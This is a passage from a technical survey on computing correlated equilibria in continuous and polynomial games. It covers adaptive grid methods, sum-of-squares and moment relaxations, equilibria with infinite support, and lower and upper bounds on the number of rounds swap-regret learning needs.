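Most of the actions on a fine grid play no part in the equilibrium. In 2007, Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, in *Characterization and Computation of Correlated Equilibria in Infinite Games*, proposed a way to choose the grid gradually. Start with a few actions for each player. Among the distributions on the current grid, find the one with the lowest regret, where players may deviate to any action in $[-1,1]$. This means minimizing $\varepsilon$ subject to

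$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\bigl[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\bigr] \le \varepsilon_{i,a_i}, \qquad \sum_{a_i} \varepsilon_{i,a_i} \le \varepsilon,$$

for every player $i$, every grid action $a_i$ and every replacement $b$ in $[-1,1]$. The numbers $\varepsilon_{i,a_i}$ are the allowances for each recommendation. Then take a player whose regret equals $\varepsilon$, add that player's best replacements to the grid, and solve again.

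In the example, the grid starts with only $(0,0)$. Player 1 would gain 1.956 by playing 1, so the method adds 1 to player 1's actions. It then puts about 55.5% of the probability on $(1,0)$ and the rest on $(0,0)$, which equalizes the players' regrets at 0.870. Player 2's best replacement for 0 is 0.913, so the method adds 0.913 to player 2's actions. The regret falls to 0.061, and adding $y = 1$ reduces it to $8 \times 10^{-9}$, which is zero to within numerical error. The method needed three additions, while a grid of 50 midpoints for each player left a regret of 0.091.

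### Where the heuristic gets stuck

The method worked well on random games, and Stein conjectured in his thesis that some rule of this kind always converges. But Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2008), in *Convergent Adaptive Discretization Methods for Computing Correlated Equilibria of Polynomial Games*, found that the natural version can fail, even in a finite game. In their example both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the two actions chosen but not on who chooses which:

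| Actions chosen | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| both $a$ | 0 |
| one $a$, one $b$ | 1 |
| one $a$, one $c$ | 0 |
| both $b$ | 5 |
| one $b$, one $c$ | 7 |
| both $c$ | 0 |

Suppose the grid starts with $a$ for each player. Either player would gain 1 by switching to $b$, so the method adds $b$ for both. It then minimizes regret over the four joint actions on the grid, and the minimum is still at $(a,a)$, with a regret of 1. Moving probability to joint actions that contain $b$ raises the regret, because a player whose opponent plays $b$ does best by playing $c$, for a payoff of 7. The best replacement for $a$ is therefore still $b$, which is already on the grid, so the method adds nothing and stops making progress, although $(b,c)$ is a Nash equilibrium that gives both players a payoff of 7.

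The repair is to also require that the distribution be an exact correlated equilibrium when players can switch only to actions on the grid. On the grid $\{a,b\}$, $b$ is always better than $a$, so this condition rules out $(a,a)$ and allows only the distribution that puts all the probability on $(b,b)$. Its regret is 2, which is higher than before. But each player now wants to switch to $c$, so the method adds $c$ and then finds an exact equilibrium.

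Stein and colleagues built the same trap into a polynomial game, with the common payoff

$$(1-x^2)(3y^2+6y+5) + (1-y^2)(3x^2+6x+5).$$

The actions $-1$, 0 and 1 correspond to $a$, $b$ and $c$, with payoffs twice as large. Starting from $-1$, the original heuristic's regret stays at 2 forever. The repaired method's regret goes from 2 to 4 to 0, and the method ends with probability 0.4922 on each of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and 0.0156 on $(1,1)$. The first two joint actions give each player a payoff of 14 and the third gives 0, so this is not the best equilibrium. The method stops at the first exact equilibrium it finds, and its inventors left open how to steer it towards one with a high total payoff.

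The extra condition guarantees that the regret goes to zero in every continuous game with finitely many players. Suppose the regret were at least some $\varepsilon > 0$ in infinitely many rounds. Each action set can be divided into finitely many pieces, small enough that moving within a piece changes the player's payoff by at most $\varepsilon/2$. After some round, every piece that will ever contain a grid action already contains one. The next time the regret is at least $\varepsilon$, the method adds replacements that together gain at least $\varepsilon$ on average. Each replacement shares a piece with an older grid action that is at most $\varepsilon/2$ worse, so switching to the older actions would gain at least $\varepsilon/2$. This contradicts the extra condition, under which switches within the grid gain nothing.

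The proof doesn't limit the number of rounds, and Stein and colleagues know of no bound on the rate of convergence. The regret can also rise between rounds. In a three-player game with random payoffs of degree 4, the regrets in successive rounds were 0.99, 4.16, 5.76, 0.57, 0.28, 0.16 and $10^{-7}$. The final grid had three actions for one player and six for each of the others, or 108 joint actions. To guarantee the same accuracy, a fixed grid would need over 2,000 actions for each player and more than ten billion joint actions, even with $M = 1$. The equilibrium the method found was not a product distribution, so the players' actions were correlated. These examples are small, and each player's action is a single number.

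### Checking infinitely many replacements at once

Each round of the adaptive method has to satisfy a condition for every replacement $b$ in $[-1,1]$. Polynomial payoffs make this possible without a second grid, because the gain from switching to $b$ is a polynomial in $b$ whose coefficients are linear in the unknown probabilities. Each condition therefore requires a polynomial to be non-negative on $[-1,1]$.

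On the main example, the repaired method passes through the joint action $(1,0)$, where player 2 would gain $2.76b - 1.044b^2$ by playing $b$ instead of 0. To show that this never exceeds 1.716, write the difference as

$$1.716 - 2.76b + 1.044b^2 \;=\; 1.38(1-b)^2 + 0.336(1-b^2).$$

Both terms on the right are non-negative for $b$ between $-1$ and 1, so the bound holds at every point of the interval. The difference is zero only at $b = 1$, so this is the action to add next. With it added, the method reaches $(1,1)$ and solves this game one round sooner than the original heuristic.

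By a classical theorem, this kind of proof always exists. Every polynomial that is non-negative on $[-1,1]$ equals $s(b) + (1-b^2)\,r(b)$, where $s$ and $r$ are sums of squares of polynomials. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as $v^\top Q v$, where $v = (1, b, b^2, \dots)$ and $Q$ is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix for which $c^\top Q c \ge 0$ for every vector $c$. A computer can therefore find $s$ and $r$ by searching for such matrices. For $1.38(1-b)^2$, the matrix has 1.38 on the diagonal and $-1.38$ off it.

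A semidefinite program minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear equations and the requirement that a matrix be positive semidefinite. It generalises a linear program, and standard solvers handle it efficiently. The solver's dual solution also gives the values of $b$ at which the conditions are tight, so the method gets its new actions from the same computation.

The theorem holds for polynomials in one variable. When an action is a vector, some non-negative polynomials aren't sums of squares, so one has to approximate the condition with a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs. Concave games allow an easier method, because finding the best replacement for a recommendation is a convex problem.

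### Later methods that add actions

Several later methods also add actions step by step, but they look for a Nash equilibrium in each round. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) gives an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games that solves the game restricted to the current actions, adds a best reply for each player, and repeats. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the algorithm reaches an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with finite support in finitely many rounds. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the approach to any number of players and general payoffs.

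*Computing Nash equilibria for integer programming games* (2020) studies games in which some of the numbers in an action must be integers. Its sampled generation method adds one deviation by one player in each round. The method reaches an ε-equilibrium in finitely many rounds if the action sets are bounded and no player's payoff changes by more than $L$ times the change in that player's own action. Until it stops, each new action is more than $\varepsilon/L$ from all of that player's earlier ones, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many such actions.

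The paper gives an example with payoffs $-x^2 + xy$ and $-y^2 + xy$, in which the best reply is always half the opponent's action. Both players start at 10, and their actions halve each round, approaching the equilibrium at $(0,0)$. The largest gain from deviating falls by a factor of four each round and drops below $10^{-6}$ after 14 rounds, but the method never reaches the equilibrium exactly.

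In a two-player zero-sum game, a linear program finds the Nash equilibrium of each finite game. With general payoffs, finding a Nash equilibrium is believed to be hard even for two players, but a linear program can still find a correlated equilibrium. The integer-programming paper extends the method to correlated equilibria, and the overview *Integer Programming Games* (2023) lists it as computing both Nash and correlated equilibria when the payoffs are sums of products of one-player functions and don't change too fast.

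The convergence proof of Stein and colleagues also covers a simple version of their method for any continuous game. The proof requires only that the distribution is an exact correlated equilibrium on the grid and that the method adds best replies to all of a player's recommendations. One could therefore alternate between solving a linear program and searching for best replies, without minimizing the regret over the whole continuum in each round.

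That procedure could in principle run on the Sioux Falls game, because finding a best reply there is a convex problem. But in 53 dimensions a bounded set can hold a huge number of actions that are all more than $\varepsilon/L$ apart, so the guarantee is no better than for a fixed grid.

Recent work has mostly turned to other kinds of equilibrium. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of dimensions, but for a weaker equilibrium that only has to resist linear departure functions. *DiffNash* (October 2026) looks for Nash equilibria. It aims to fix a problem with earlier neural networks, which can miss some of the separate clusters of actions in a mixed strategy when the action space has many dimensions.

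### Moments instead of a grid

A grid method finds only one equilibrium, or something close to one, so it can't show that an equilibrium is unique or that no equilibrium has a higher total payoff. Methods that use moments can show both. The moments of a joint-action distribution are the averages of products of powers of the actions, such as the averages of $x$, $y^2$ and $xy^3$.

The method rests on the characterisation of correlated equilibria that uses squares of polynomials as weights, which requires that

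$$\int p(a_i)^2\,\bigl[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr]\,d\mu(a) \;\le\; 0$$

for every player, every replacement $b$ and every polynomial $p$. If the payoffs are polynomials, the integral is linear in the moments of $\mu$. The method of order $d$ imposes the condition only for polynomials $p$ of degree at most $d$.

At order 0, the weight $p^2$ is a constant, and the condition requires that no constant deviation is profitable, which is the test for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Higher orders let the weight depend on the recommendation. Consider the matching game with payoffs $-(x-y)^2$, and a mediator who draws $t$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and recommends $t$ to player 1 and $3t/4$ to player 2. At order 0, player 1's best constant deviation loses $5/192$, so the distribution passes. At order 1, the weight can be $t^2$, which emphasises high recommendations. Player 1's weighted expected gain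 from deviating to $b$ is then $-b^2/3 + 3b/8 - 1/10$. At $b = 9/16$ this is about 0.0055, which is positive, so the distribution fails.

One doesn't have to try all the weights separately. A polynomial of degree 1 is $c_0 + c_1 x$, and averaging its square times the gain gives $c^\top M(b)\,c$, where

$$M(b) \;=\; \int \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ x & x^2 \end{pmatrix} \bigl[u_1(b,y) - u_1(x,y)\bigr]\,d\mu.$$

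The condition holds for all weights of this degree if $c^\top M(b)\,c \le 0$ for every $c$ and every $b$ in $[-1,1]$. A semidefinite program can also check this, using a version of the sums-of-squares theorem for matrices.

One can find all equilibria by treating the moments as the unknowns. These unknowns must be the moments of some distribution, which restricts their values. For instance, the average of $x^2$ can't be smaller than the square of the average of $x$. For distributions of a single number in $[-1,1]$, semidefinite conditions express these restrictions exactly. For joint distributions of several numbers, no finite set of semidefinite conditions is exact in general, but a sequence of such sets comes arbitrarily close.

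Each order gives a set that contains the moments of every correlated equilibrium, and usually other moments too. These sets shrink as the order increases and converge to the set of correlated equilibrium moments. Maximizing the total payoff over any of them gives an upper bound on the total payoff of every correlated equilibrium. In the main example, the sets of order 0 and 1 allow a range of payoffs, but the set of order 2 is a single point, which proves that $(1,1)$ is the only correlated equilibrium.

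The number of unknowns grows much more slowly with the dimension than the number of grid points does, but still too fast for the traffic game. In that game, the travel time on a link depends on the fourth power of its traffic, so the costs are polynomials of degree 5. Since the matrix conditions involve even degrees, one would need all moments up to degree 6 in 106 variables, about 2.4 billion in total. As with the adaptive grids, Stein and colleagues don't know how fast the sequence converges.

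Later papers use the same sequence of relaxations for other problems in game theory. *Nash Equilibrium Problems of Polynomials* (2020) applies it to Nash equilibria, and *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) applies it to games in which players forget what they knew earlier.

### Equilibria with infinite support

In general, the sequence of relaxations can't stop at a fixed order, because no finite list of moments determines whether a distribution is a correlated equilibrium. The reason is that extreme equilibria, which are not averages of two different equilibria, can involve arbitrarily many joint actions.

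Stein and colleagues construct such equilibria in the game with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$. This game is equivalent to matching pennies where each player chooses the probability of playing 1 instead of $-1$. The players' average actions are then $x$ and $y$, and the first player's average payoff is $xy$.

Their finite equilibria are closed walks over joint actions. A walk starts at some $(x,y)$ with neither action equal to zero. The players then take turns, starting with player 2, and each switches to a new action of the opposite sign while the other's action stays fixed, until the walk returns to its start. Every action then occurs in exactly two joint actions, one where the opponent's action is positive and one where it is negative. The table of eight joint actions above is one such walk. Probabilities proportional to $1/|xy|$ make it, and every other such walk, an extreme equilibrium.

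There are many such walks. If each player has five positive and five negative actions, the game has 625 extreme Nash equilibria, and Stein and colleagues' formula gives 97,712,625 extreme correlated equilibria. If the players can use the whole interval, the walks can be arbitrarily long.

The support is infinite if the walk never returns to its starting point. In one such construction, $|x|$ and $|y|$ range from 0.2 to 0.8. In three of the four quadrants, the support lies on the diagonals where $|x| = |y|$. In the first quadrant, where $x$ and $y$ are both positive, $y$ equals $x + 1/\sqrt{5}$, minus 0.6 if that sum is 0.8 or more. A walk that starts with $x = 0.5$ moves player 2 to about 0.347, then passes through the other three quadrants at this absolute value and returns to the first quadrant with $x$ at about 0.347. On the next four visits there, $x$ is about 0.794, 0.642, 0.489 and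 0.336.

Each circuit shifts $x$ around a loop of length 0.6 by the same irrational fraction of the loop, so the walk never returns to an earlier point. The probability spreads along line segments with a density proportional to $1/|xy|$, and the averages cancel as before. If player 1 is told to play 0.5, then $y$ is 0.347 with probability 0.59 or $-0.5$ with probability 0.41.

This equilibrium is also extreme. Each walk has probability zero, so the proof can't follow a single walk and instead uses the fact that an irrational shift is ergodic, meaning that any set of points the shift maps to itself has either zero length or the full length of the loop. If the equilibrium were an average of two different ones, both would be unchanged by the shift once the factor $1/|xy|$ is cancelled. By ergodicity, both would then equal the original equilibrium.

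### Why Nash equilibria have a finite description

If the payoffs in a polynomial game have degree at most $m$ in a player's action, and the players act independently, then everyone's average payoff depends on that player's mixed strategy only through its first $m$ moments. We can therefore replace the mixed strategy with these $m$ numbers when looking for a Nash equilibrium. These moments aren't enough for correlated equilibria, which also depend on what each recommendation reveals about the other players' actions.

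Stein writes the search for Nash equilibria as an optimization problem over the players' moments and a number $p_i$ for each player, which must be at least as high as the payoff of every action against the others' moments. The problem is to maximize the sum of each player's payoff minus $p_i$, which is never positive and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs contain products of different players' unknown moments, so the problem generally isn't convex. In a two-player zero-sum game the payoffs cancel, leaving only $-(p_1 + p_2)$, and the problem becomes a semidefinite program that finds an exact Nash equilibrium. Since a Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, the program finds one correlated equilibrium in any of these games, including the $xy$ game, whose full set of correlated equilibria is complicated.

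If a list of $m$ moments comes from a mixed strategy, it also comes from a mixed strategy that uses at most $m+1$ actions. Every polynomial game therefore has a Nash equilibrium with finite support. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2007) proves this for a wider class of games and bounds the number of actions used. In the three-player example of degree 4, five actions per player are enough, so some correlated equilibrium uses at most 125 joint actions.

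Polynomial games have finitely supported correlated equilibria, but Stein and colleagues know of no proof that doesn't go through Nash equilibria. A direct proof can't work by showing that every extreme correlated equilibrium has finite support, because the walk that never closes is a counterexample. They suggest that a direct, constructive proof might lead to a provably efficient algorithm, and leave finding such a proof as an open problem.

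## Learning by repeated play and the number of rounds it takes

Grid and moment methods need someone who knows every player's payoff function. Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium without such a planner, or a coordinator who queries them, by playing the same game many times and adjusting to the results. Each player then needs to know only their own payoffs, but the number of rounds required can be enormous when actions have many dimensions.

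### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose that in round $t$ a player chooses a mixed strategy $p^t$, and afterwards works out $r^t(b)$, the average payoff that action $b$ would have earned against the mixed strategies the others used. With finitely many actions, the player's swap regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{\varphi}\; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_a p^t(a)\,\bigl[r^t(\varphi(a)) - r^t(a)\bigr].$$

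The record of play is the joint-action distribution obtained by picking one of the $T$ rounds at random and drawing each player's action from their mixed strategy in that round. The average gain from a departure function is linear in the distribution, so the gain against the record is the average of the gains in each round, which is the expression inside the maximum that defines swap regret. Each player's correlated regret under the record therefore equals their swap regret. If no player's swap regret exceeds ε, the record is an ε-correlated equilibrium.

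Players choose independently within each round, but the record of their play can still be correlated. Suppose the drivers in Chicken take turns, with Row driving on in odd rounds and Column in even ones. The record then has the same distribution as the traffic light, and neither driver has any swap regret. They coordinate through their shared history instead of the mediator's coin. In general, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria but may not converge to any one of them, and the play from round to round may never settle.

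In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra derive correlated equilibrium from calibrated forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Suppose each of two players makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and plays a best reply to each forecast. Over all the rounds in which a player chose action $a$, the opponent's average play is then an average of forecasts to which $a$ was a best reply. So $a$ is also a best reply to that average, and the player would not have gained by replacing it.

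Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* proposed regret-matching, a rule that needs no forecasts. Each player calculates how much higher their average payoff would be if they had replaced the action they just played with some other action in every past round where they played it. The player then switches to each better alternative with a probability proportional to that gain. Suppose Row swerved in six of ten rounds of Chicken, and Column swerved in five of those six. Driving on in those six rounds would have gained Row 1 in each of the five and lost 2 in the other, for a total of $5 \times 1 - 2 = 3$, or 0.3 per round over the ten rounds, so Row will sometimes switch. If everyone follows the rule, the record of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

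### One learner for each action

Constant deviations are easier to guard against, so it helps to bound the number of rounds for them first. The standard method, exponential weights, gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\eta G}$, where $G$ is the action's total payoff so far and $\eta$ sets how quickly the learner reacts. With $N$ actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable $\eta$, the constant-deviation regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{\ln N/T}$. With 1,000 actions, about 2,760 rounds are enough to bring this regret down to 0.1.

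Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, turn any method of this kind into one that controls swap regret. They run $N$ copies of it, one for each action. The copy for action $a$ proposes a distribution $q_a$ over what to play in place of $a$, and the learner plays a distribution $p$ that satisfies

$$p(b) \;=\; \sum_a p(a)\,q_a(b)$$

for every action $b$. Replacing each action according to its copy's proposal then leaves the learner's distribution unchanged. Suppose there are two actions, the copy for L proposes L with probability 0.9, and the copy for R proposes L with probability 0.3. The learner plays L with probability 0.75, because $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. Von Stengel's existence proof for finite games relies on the same balance.

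After the round, the learner gives the copy for $a$ every action's payoff multiplied by $p(a)$. Because of the balance, the copies' payoffs add up to the learner's own. For any departure function $\varphi$, the copy for $a$ does almost as well as it would have done by always playing $\varphi(a)$. The learner therefore does almost as well as $\varphi$ would have done, with a shortfall of at most the sum of the copies' regrets.

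If the learner plays $a$ for an expected $W_a$ rounds, the copy for $a$ has a total regret of around $\sqrt{W_a \ln N}$. The $W_a$ add up to $T$, so the sum of these regrets is largest when the $W_a$ are all equal, which gives $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$. Dividing by $T$ gives an average swap regret of at most about $\sqrt{N \ln N/T}$. Reaching a swap regret of ε therefore takes about $N \ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is about 690,000 for 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1. Ignoring the logarithm, the number of rounds grows as $N/\varepsilon^2$.

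Blum and Mansour also proved that about $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are necessary if the learner has to play a single action in each round, even one chosen at random, against an adversary who reacts to past play. When there are many actions, each is drawn only a few times, and by chance some other action would have done better in those rounds. Blum and Mansour left open whether fewer rounds would be enough if regret were computed from the mixed strategies instead of the sampled actions.

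Learning takes even longer if players see only the payoff of the action they took, like a driver who learns the travel time only on the route taken. Blum and Mansour's bound for this case is about $N^3 \ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and Stoltz soon improved it to $N^2 \ln N/\varepsilon^2$.

### A continuum of actions

A grid with $k$ points in each of $D$ dimensions has $N = k^D$ actions, so the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Without a grid, the number of actions is infinite, but Stoltz and Lugosi proved that play can still converge to the set of correlated equilibria. The empirical distribution of the players' actions does so if the action sets are convex and compact, the payoffs are continuous, and every player follows a suitable regret-minimizing strategy.

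Learning is possible on a continuum because a player can learn about departure functions instead of actions. Suppose a learner gives weights to a finite list of continuous departure functions. Some distribution over actions stays the same when an action is drawn from it and then changed by a function drawn according to the weights. If the learner plays this distribution, the weighted average of the functions' gains is exactly zero. Exponential weights keeps the best function's gain close to that average. The number of rounds needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of functions. For all $N^N$ departure functions of a finite game with $N$ actions, this again gives $N \ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, although the list is far too long to keep track of. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) teaches a general method of this kind, by Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, after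 Blum and Mansour's algorithm.

When the action sets are convex, continuous departure functions are enough to test for equilibrium. There are infinitely many of them, but some infinite sequence of them approximates all the others as closely as desired, and the learner can introduce its members gradually. Stoltz and Lugosi's theorem concerns the limit and does not say how many rounds are needed.

Convergence in this sense is also weaker than low correlated regret. The record of actions can converge to an equilibrium while each player's correlated regret stays at about 1/2 because no action repeats, as with the list sampled from the uniform equilibrium of the game with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$. Any fixed continuous departure function gains less as the list grows, but the best departure function changes with the list. A mediator would do better to draw fresh actions from the mixed strategies that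 the players used than to reuse the recorded actions.

### Learners at different speeds

Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, and Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, independently answered Blum and Mansour's question with nearly the same algorithm. Both algorithms run copies of an ordinary constant-deviation learner at different speeds, instead of running one copy for each action.

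Suppose the constant-deviation learner reaches a regret of $\delta$ in $M$ rounds. The algorithm runs $h$ copies of this learner, one per level, for $T = M^h$ rounds. The slowest copy uses only $M$ distributions in the whole game. Each copy below it changes its distribution $M$ times as often as the one above and restarts whenever the one above changes, so the fastest copy changes every round. In each round, the algorithm plays the average of the $h$ current distributions. With $M = 3$ and $h = 2$, the game has nine rounds. The slow copy changes after rounds 3 and 6, and the fast copy changes after every round and restarts whenever the slow copy changes.

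To see why this works, let $S_0$ be the average payoff of the best single action over the whole game. Let $S_1$ be the average payoff from playing the best fixed action in each of $M$ equal blocks, $S_2$ the same with $M^2$ blocks, and so on up to $S_h$, where each block is a single round. Using more blocks cannot lower the payoff, so these numbers never decrease from $S_0$ to $S_h$, and since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the total increase is at most 1.

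Consider the slowest copy. It earns at least $S_0 - \delta$, because it competes with the best fixed action for the whole game. It holds its distribution constant within each of the $M$ blocks, so whatever replaces its actions in a block earns at most what the best fixed action for that block earns. A departure function can therefore raise its payoff to at most $S_1$, a gain of at most $S_1 - S_0 + \delta$. By the same argument, the gain at the next level is at most $S_2 - S_1 + \delta$, and so on. When one averages over the $h$ levels, the intermediate terms cancel, and the swap regret is at most

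$$\frac{S_h - S_0}{h} + \delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{h} + \delta.$$

The number of actions matters only through $M$, which grows with $\ln N$. The algorithm therefore reaches a swap regret of ε in about $(\log N)^{1/\varepsilon}$ rounds, up to factors in the exponent and the base. For a fixed ε, this is polynomial in $\log N$, whereas Blum and Mansour's bound is proportional to $N$.

The method also works with infinitely many actions, as long as some learner can keep constant-deviation regret low. Dagan and colleagues conclude that every game in which players can do this has ε-correlated equilibria for all ε > 0, even if its payoffs are not continuous. Sion and Wolfe's zero-sum game has no approximate equilibria, so no learner can keep this regret low in it.

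A fixed ε also gives the record of play a short description, since the record is a mixture of one product distribution per round. Players can estimate their payoffs from samples, without knowing one another's mixed strategies exactly. Peng and Rubinstein use sampling to find an ε-correlated equilibrium of a two-player game with roughly $N$ payoff queries, up to powers of $\log N$, although each player's payoff table has $N^2$ entries. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes nearly $N^2$ queries.

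### A hundred yes-or-no choices

A player who makes a hundred yes-or-no choices has $N = 2^{100}$ actions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A player who chooses a hundred numbers between 0 and 1, with a payoff linear in them, effectively has the same number, since the player can use only the corners of the cube without lowering the payoff. Here are the bounds for ε = 0.1, first without their hidden factors and then with them.

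| | Formula | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for each action | $N/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.3 \times 10^{32}$ |
| The same, with the logarithm | $N \ln N/\varepsilon^2$ | $8.8 \times 10^{33}$ |
| Copies at different speeds | $(\log_2 N)^{1/\varepsilon}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| The same, as Peng and Rubinstein's proof counts | $(16 \ln N/\varepsilon^2)^{2/\varepsilon}$ | $8 \times 10^{100}$ |

If we ignore hidden factors, the newer algorithm needs about a trillion times fewer rounds, but $10^{20}$ rounds would still take over 3,000 years at a billion rounds per second. If we include them, the newer algorithm needs more rounds. The proof uses twenty levels and a regret of 0.05 at each. Using eleven levels and a smaller regret at each lowers the count to about $10^{72}$, still far above $10^{34}$.

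Dagan and colleagues acknowledge that the new bound is better only when ε is well above $\log\log N/\log N$. For $N = 2^{100}$ that ratio is 0.06, so ε = 0.1 is not far enough above it. At ε = 0.5, the formula from Peng and Rubinstein's proof gives $4 \times 10^{14}$ rounds, compared with $3.5 \times 10^{32}$ for one copy per action. However, a regret of half the range of payoffs is a weak guarantee.

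### Why accuracy is expensive

Peng and Rubinstein also proved that no algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on $1/\varepsilon$. While the number of rounds $T$ is well below $N$, an adversary can force any learner to have a swap regret of at least about $1/\log T$, so squaring the number of rounds only halves this lower bound.

Dagan and colleagues prove a similar bound with an adversary that uses a binary tree. The tree has one leaf for each round, and its vertices are the learner's actions. In round $t$, the adversary picks a random vertex on the path from the root to the $t$-th leaf from the left. That action has reward 1 and every other action has reward 0. Vertices further down the path are more likely to be picked. With four rounds, the root has probability 1/6, the vertex below it 1/3 and the leaf 1/2.

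A learner who plays a vertex above the leaf would have done better with the next vertex down. A learner who plays off the path earns nothing. The leaf is on the path for only one round, and in a large tree it usually isn't the one selected. But suppose the learner plays a vertex while its left child is on the path, and regrets not having played the child. If the learner keeps playing the same vertex after the path moves to the right child, it collects payoffs that the left child no longer gets, and the regret disappears.

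To prevent this, the adversary gives each vertex two actions. Halfway through the rounds in which a vertex is on the path, the adversary tosses a coin to decide whether to switch permanently from one action to the other. With probability 1/4, the switch happens at the vertex but not at its left child, so their actions are rewarded in exactly the same rounds. The learner then cannot later make up for having played the vertex instead of the child.

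### The lower bound in d dimensions

The tree adversary can give a positive payoff to any single action and zero to the rest. An adversary has much less freedom when payoffs are linear on a convex set of dimension $d$. The cube $[0,1]^d$ has $2^d$ corners, but $d$ numbers determine all their payoffs, so a learner who sees the payoff at one corner learns something about the others. A learner might use this to reach a swap regret of $\varepsilon$ in a number of rounds polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

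Anagnostides and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. For some action sets of arbitrarily large dimension $d$, no learner can guarantee an expected swap regret below ε within

$$T \;\le\; \exp\Bigl(\Omega\bigl(\min\{d^{1/14},\, \varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

rounds, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. The payoffs are linear, and the adversary fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The theorem assumes nothing about computing power, so it holds for a learner who can do unlimited calculation between rounds, and it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It first appeared in the preprint *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024).

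If ε is fixed as $d$ grows, the minimum is $\varepsilon^{-1/6}$, so the bound is a constant. This is consistent with the 2023 algorithms, which need a number of rounds polynomial in $d$ for fixed ε. The bound grows with $d$ only if ε shrinks as $d$ grows. At $\varepsilon = d^{-3/7}$ the two terms are equal, and the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial in $d$.

The bound is too weak to be of much use for particular games. In the traffic game on the Sioux Falls network, each player's flows have 53 free dimensions, so the exponent $d^{1/14}$ is about 1.3. It reaches 10 only when $d$ is $10^{14}$. The bound is also far below the number of rounds the best algorithms use, which is about $d^{1/\varepsilon}$, again with hidden factors in the exponent.

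### Hiding the actions in random vectors

The proof embeds the tree adversary's problem in a game with linear payoffs. The learner picks one of $k$ rows and then a plus or minus sign for each of $n$ columns in that row. A strategy is a $k \times n$ table with $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$ in the chosen row and zeros elsewhere, so the dimension is only $d = kn$, although there are $k \cdot 2^n$ such tables. The adversary also picks a table, and the learner's payoff is the inner product of the two, which is 1 if the tables are equal and 0 if they use different rows. The convex action set consists of all weighted averages of these tables, but since payoffs are linear, the learner gains nothing by using averages instead of mixed strategies.

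Random tables in the same row are nearly orthogonal, meaning their inner product is close to zero. Among a million random tables with 10,000 columns, the probability that some pair has an inner product above 0.08 in absolute value is at most about 1.3%. The number of tables that can be nearly orthogonal in this way grows exponentially with the number of columns.

The tree has $k$ levels, one for each row. For each action at a level, the new adversary secretly draws a random table in the corresponding row. When the tree adversary would reward an action, the new adversary plays that action's table. A learner earns 1 by playing the same table and about 0 by playing another hidden table. Although the payoffs are linear, they nearly reproduce a problem in which exponentially many actions have unrelated payoffs.

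The learner can also play tables outside the hidden collection, so the proof has to show that these don't help. A learner can't aim for a hidden table before the adversary first plays it, because the table is random and independent of everything the learner has seen. The probability that a given table has an inner product above ε with the hidden table is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$.

Blending tables that have already appeared looks more promising. For three hidden tables in one row, the blend can give each column the sign that the majority of them have. It then agrees with each table in about three quarters of the columns, so its inner product with each is about 1/2, and the three inner products total about 3/2. In the tree problem, the probabilities in a mixed strategy over three actions add up to 1, so the blend seems to achieve a higher total than any strategy could there.

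The tree adversary rules this out by going through the actions at each level from left to right and never returning to an earlier one. By the time the learner has seen all three tables, only the most recent can still give a reward. So the proof translates any table the learner plays into the tree problem by finding the last hidden action whose table has an inner product above ε with the played table. If that inner product is $\beta$, the translated learner plays that action with probability $\beta$ and otherwise plays a dummy action that never gives a reward. Apart from lucky guesses, the original learner earns at most ε more per round than the translated one.

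The translated learner must have substantial swap regret, because every learner in the tree problem does. It is at least $1/(Ck^6)$ for some constant $C$. The departure function that achieves this gain corresponds to one on the tables, which gains almost as much. Let $\delta$ be the bound on the probability that some pair of hidden tables isn't nearly orthogonal, which also limits the effect of lucky guesses. The original learner's expected swap regret is then at least

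$$\frac{1}{Ck^6} - 2\varepsilon - 5\delta.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 1/(4Ck^6)$ and choosing enough columns to make $5\delta \le \varepsilon$ leaves a regret of at least ε.

The exponent 1/14 comes from counting columns. Keeping $N$ random tables nearly orthogonal to within ε takes about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ columns, which is proportional to $k^{12} \log N$. The tree has at most about $\log N$ levels, so this is at most about $(\log N)^{13}$ columns, and multiplying by the number of rows gives $d \approx (\log N)^{14}$. The tree adversary can continue for about $N/4$ rounds, which is exponential in $d^{1/14}$.

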